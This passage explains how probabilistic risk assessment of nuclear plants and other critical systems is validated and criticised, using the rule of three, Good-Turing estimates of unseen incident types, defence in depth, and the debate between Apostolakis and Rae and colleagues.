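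The most critical computer systems face even stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Under the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to accumulate. This requirement prompted their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which argued that such requirements are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of critical software but states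 that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

A clean record gives only modest confidence about the future. Suppose an owner has no other information and treats every accident rate as equally plausible before the plant starts. After T years without an accident, the chance of another t years without one is

T ÷ (T + t),

so 30 good years give only a 50 per cent chance of 30 more. This is too gloomy for a real plant, because the owner has good reasons to think some rates more likely than others, including the PRA. But those reasons then supply most of the confidence. As Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, observe, 40 years without an accident are negligible evidence for an estimate of one in a million years. At the example plant, 40 good years are very likely even if the true total is eleven times the reported one.

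Combining the records of many plants gives a longer record but assumes that the plants are alike and independent. A hundred reactors do not provide a hundred separate tests of a flood that would strike them all at once. Owners also change their plants, and evidence from before a change may not apply afterwards.

### Counting incidents that have happened only once

Minor incidents are much more common than accidents, and their variety is evidence of how many kinds remain unseen. The Good-Turing estimate uses that variety. It takes its name from Alan Turing, who devised it during his wartime work on codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953:

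chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents

Suppose a group of plants has recorded 20 incidents. Six types occurred once, four occurred twice and two occurred three times. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent.

This works because any of the 20 incidents could have come last, and it would then have been of a new type only if no other incident shared its type. That is true of six of the 20. More formally, if a type makes up a share p of all incidents, the probability that it is absent from the first n and then turns up next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the probability that the next incident is of a new type. The expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is almost the same, since it is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types.

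The estimate does not require guessing how many types of incident exist, but it assumes that incidents are independent, that each type keeps the same frequency, and that plants report every type equally well. Real plants violate all of these assumptions to some extent. For example, a good owner removes the cause of an incident after it happens, so old types become rarer and a larger share of the next incidents will be new.

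The result also depends on how the analyst sorts incidents into types. With categories as broad as "pump failure", almost every type will recur and the estimate will be near zero. If the categories separate incidents by every detail, no two incidents will match and the estimate will be 100 per cent. The analyst should therefore fix the categories before counting. The estimate is also uncertain because 20 incidents is a small sample. If the next two incidents repeat two types from the group of six, the estimate falls to 4 in 22, or 18 per cent. If they are of two new types, it rises to 8 in 22, or 36 per cent.

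Even an accurate figure of 30 per cent would give only the new types' share of incidents, not their share of the risk. The new types could all be harmless, or one of them could start a failure path with only one weak safeguard. The analyst would have to assume that new types are as dangerous as old ones to turn the figure into an accident frequency.

Incident records may be more useful for finding paths than for estimating their total probability. The disturbance that starts the eleventh path at the example plant occurs 0.1 times a year, so across a hundred such plants it would occur about ten times a year but cause only one accident in a decade. Someone who noticed that this disturbance was not on the list could find the path before it caused an accident. This would not work for a path that starts with an ordinary disturbance and becomes dangerous only because the pump room is flooded.

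### Precautions that do not need an estimate

Regulators still rely on precautions that engineers used to make plants safer long before anyone could calculate the probability of an accident. One is the physical safety margin. A pipe that can withstand three times its normal pressure will survive an unexpected doubling, whatever the cause. But the extra strength doesn't protect against other hazards, such as a basement flood that disables a pump.

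Defence in depth covers more kinds of unforeseen failure. The designer places several kinds of protection one behind another, so that people outside the plant come to harm only if all of them fail. The example plant's containment building is one such layer.

But more layers do not always make a plant safer. Benjamin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents become almost inevitable when subsystems share equipment and can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Each new layer adds equipment that can interact with the rest of the plant in such ways. For example, a sprinkler system that protects cables from fire may also flood the pumps underneath.

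The NRC's 1995 policy on PRA encouraged its use but required it to support defence in depth. Drouin and colleagues explain how the NRC applies this policy when a plant owner requests a change, such as to how long a pump may stay out of service. If the owner's PRA has a known gap, the owner can extend the PRA, narrow the request to avoid affecting the missing part, or show that the missing part does not matter.

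Sometimes a hazard can obviously be dismissed, as with avalanches at a plant in the desert. Otherwise the owner can do a bounding analysis, which must assume the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. For fire in a particular room, the owner could assume that every fire destroys everything there and that nobody puts it out. The owner may not dismiss a hazard merely because the designers allowed for it. This rule would have helped at plants whose flood walls were high enough but had missing seals.

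Nobody can predict the effects of some changes, such as relaxing the special quality requirements for less important equipment. The plant's owner instead assumes the equipment's failure rate will rise by a certain factor, shows that this would have only a small effect on the risk, and monitors the equipment to check that the factor was large enough. Monitoring counts failures from every cause, including causes nobody foresaw. It works for parts that fail fairly often, but monitoring a whole plant for long enough to make the same check would take tens of thousands of years.

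The NRC's staff demand more justification when a calculated risk is close to the limit than when it is far below it. A wide margin protects against modest omissions, because an omitted path adds a fixed amount to the total. If the limit is 0.0001 a year and the missing path contributes 0.00005, a plant with an estimate of 0.000001 stays within the limit, while one with an estimate of 0.00009 does not. The lowest estimates do depend most on a complete list, however, and no margin protects against a path like the eleventh, which exceeds the limit by itself.

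### Apostolakis's defence

George Apostolakis, the chairman who questioned Epstein about truncation and who later became an NRC commissioner, argued that critics misunderstand what PRA is for. In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2004), he wrote that responsible organizations never base a safety decision on PRA results alone. Their decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based", and the traditional safety requirements remain largely in force, so the physical margins and layers of protection are still there if a PRA misses a path.

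On this view, a PRA is valuable because it finds failure paths that older methods overlook. Apostolakis gives the example of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units, for which a failure modes and effects analysis had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 on a list of critical items. A PRA then showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the probability of losing the Shuttle or its crew, and that two of the 20 were not on the critical list. At the Tooele incinerator for chemical weapons, a PRA during construction found that vapour could build up in a furnace airlock and ignite. The operators had the airlock vented and limited how long anything could stay in it.

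Apostolakis admits that PRA deals badly or not at all with operators' mistakes during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors. On design errors, he cites an NRC study which found that only 1 per cent of the violations of plants' design requirements reported in 1998 had any safety significance. The finding partly answers Lochbaum, who had counted hundreds of design problems, although a single serious problem could still outweigh all the rest.

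Critics often mention NASA's old estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the Shuttle. Apostolakis replies that an early PRA gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76, which he calls the right order of magnitude. When he wrote, two Shuttles had been lost in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, slightly above that range. He thinks NASA's use of the numbers matters more, and says it did "very little, if anything" with them. He also says that experienced analysts are more suspicious of lower reported probabilities.

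The position has changed little since then. After Fukushima, Apostolakis started the NRC project that led to the report by Siu and colleagues. The report repeats that the NRC does not base its decisions solely on PRA results. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes a calculated risk as an input to a decision, which must also reflect how much risk the decision maker will accept.

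### The critics' answer

Rae and colleagues object that this defence depends on telling good PRAs from bad ones. Apostolakis relies on peer review to do this, but Rae and colleagues call such review "a black art", because nobody can compare a PRA's risk estimate with the true risk. They also distinguish the claim that the estimate is accurate from the claim that producing it is worth the effort.

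They reject the claim of accuracy. In the benchmark exercises they reviewed, different teams' estimates for the same accident commonly differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

Rae and colleagues say it is unproven that PRA is worth the money. The vapour in the Tooele airlock was a real danger, but nobody has tested whether engineers would have found it by spending the same effort on a cheaper method. They still believe a good PRA probably helps people design safer systems. They suggest it may even be worth commissioning several PRAs from teams with different backgrounds, because each could reveal something useful even if the totals disagree wildly.

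This is close to Apostolakis's view, since he also values what a PRA reveals more than its total. The remaining disagreement is about whether organizations use PRA this way. NRC staff begin their review by comparing the calculated risk with a numerical limit, which requires the calculated risk to be roughly right. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million flight hours and has an estimated rate of 0.8 per million. If the estimate is too low by more than 0.2 per million, the system fails the requirement while appearing to meet it.

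A checklist of flaws has been proposed to make reviews less dependent on the reviewer's skill. The flaws include omitting natural disasters, human or software contributions, organizational failures, and periods such as start-up and maintenance. A reviewer can use the checklist to catch the kinds of omission earlier analysts have made. It is presented as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Apostolakis's defence is weakest when an owner uses a PRA to remove a precaution, because doing so may cause harm if the PRA has missed some failure paths. Fixing a newly found path usually does no harm even if the PRA has missed others. Apostolakis says industries first distrust PRA, then use it to find new dangers, and finally use it to relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety. By his account, the American nuclear industry reached that last stage in 1998.

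Suppose removing a spare pump at the example plant would raise the reported total for the ten listed paths by only 1 per cent, from 0.0001 to 0.000101 accidents a year. If that pump is also the single safeguard on the unlisted eleventh path, removing it raises that path's frequency from 0.001 to 0.1 a year, or one accident a decade. Defence in depth should prevent the owner from removing the last safeguard against a disturbance, but only if somebody knows that the pump is the last one.
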